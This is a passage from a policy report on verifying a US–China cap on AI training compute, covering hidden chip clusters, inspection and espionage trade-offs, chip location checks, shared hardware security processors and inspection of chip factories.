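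These figures overstate the danger for very large clusters. Each H100 draws about 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 330,000 of them would draw some 460 megawatts, and foreign satellites would probably notice the site. If intelligence agencies can reliably find only sites with at least 10,000 H100s, a hidden site just below that size could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year. Outsiders might therefore be able to police a cap above that level without an exact count of chips, unless the cheater linked several small sites. To police a lower cap, they would need access to the factories or an informer. Huawei's chips are also harder to train on than their rated speed suggests, so a hidden cluster of them would probably do less than the table implies.

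Verification gets harder each year as AI methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a cap meant to hold capability steady would have to drop from 10^27 to about 4 × 10^25 after three years. About 1,200 hidden chips would then be enough to matter, down from 32,000.

### What inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, argue that arms control is rare because states need to see enough to judge whether a rival is complying, but what they see may also reveal weaknesses the observer could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when outside monitoring isn't enough and inspectors must enter places that do both permitted and forbidden work. China's shift to domestic chips makes this more likely for AI, because verifiers can learn less from foreign suppliers and have to ask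 Beijing for more access to its factories and data centres.

Daley applies the argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs and let each other monitor them. To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The same information would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. Even a series of totals alone could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

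Daley expects the difficulties to make one another worse. Fear of spying makes governments share less, which leaves more doubt about cheating, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks. During the nuclear test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject a treaty. Opponents of an AI treaty could treat 32 missing chips the same way.

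Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only what the treaty requires inspectors to learn and lets the inspected state audit what information left the building. Researchers have tested ways to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this could work against a government. The two sides could also test monitoring tools together before negotiating. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and AI developers may not wait that long. Once an agreement is in place, inspectors would also need to detect a forbidden training run before anyone copies the finished model.

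The MIRI draft would require a lot of disclosure, because Chinese and American officials would each see the training code and data of the other country's laboratories before medium-sized runs. Verifying limits on cables would reveal much less.

### Whether China could trust an American location check

A location check that the United States imposes on its own exports works if it lets American officials detect diverted chips, whether or not the buyer trusts it. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act present it in these terms, and one supporter described its purpose as "denying our adversaries access to computing power", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. A location check in a treaty would also have to satisfy Beijing.

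Beijing would learn very little from the current tools, because they are designed to find exported chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Chinese officials would also have to rely on hardware from an American company. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, Nvidia maintains that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The Chinese authorities nevertheless objected to the H20 on security grounds, and a law requiring chips to report their location would do little to reassure them.

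The timing method itself favours neither side, since China could run its own servers and time replies from American data centres. But Nvidia builds the secret keys into its chips during manufacture, and anyone in the United States who kept copies could send replies on behalf of chips that were somewhere else. American officials would have the same doubt about keys made by Huawei.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests several ways to build trust in the hardware. Governments could adopt an open design and review every design choice, though some would still suspect hidden flaws, as critics have suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. They could also design a new system together. Or each side could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.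 This might raise the added cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Each side could also build the sealed cases for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the cases hard to open.

Once China made its own chips, inspectors would have to watch production. If they tested one finished device in a thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 96% chance if there were 3,200. Customers would receive randomly selected devices, so a cheater could not arrange to buy the compromised ones.

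Governments would find it harder to agree on a power to switch chips off than on checks of where the chips are. The IAEA inspects reactors with governments' consent and cannot shut them down. If chips stopped working when the United States withheld a licence, it would have more power over China than nuclear inspectors have over the countries they inspect. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce that power, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

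Even a security processor that both sides trusted would cover only the chips that contained it. A country could still make powerful chips without one in an undeclared factory. The flexHEG proposal relies on a registry of chip plants and on intelligence agencies to find such factories. In China, inspectors would have to enter SMIC's plants, and Beijing would have more reason to admit them if its own inspectors could enter American ones.
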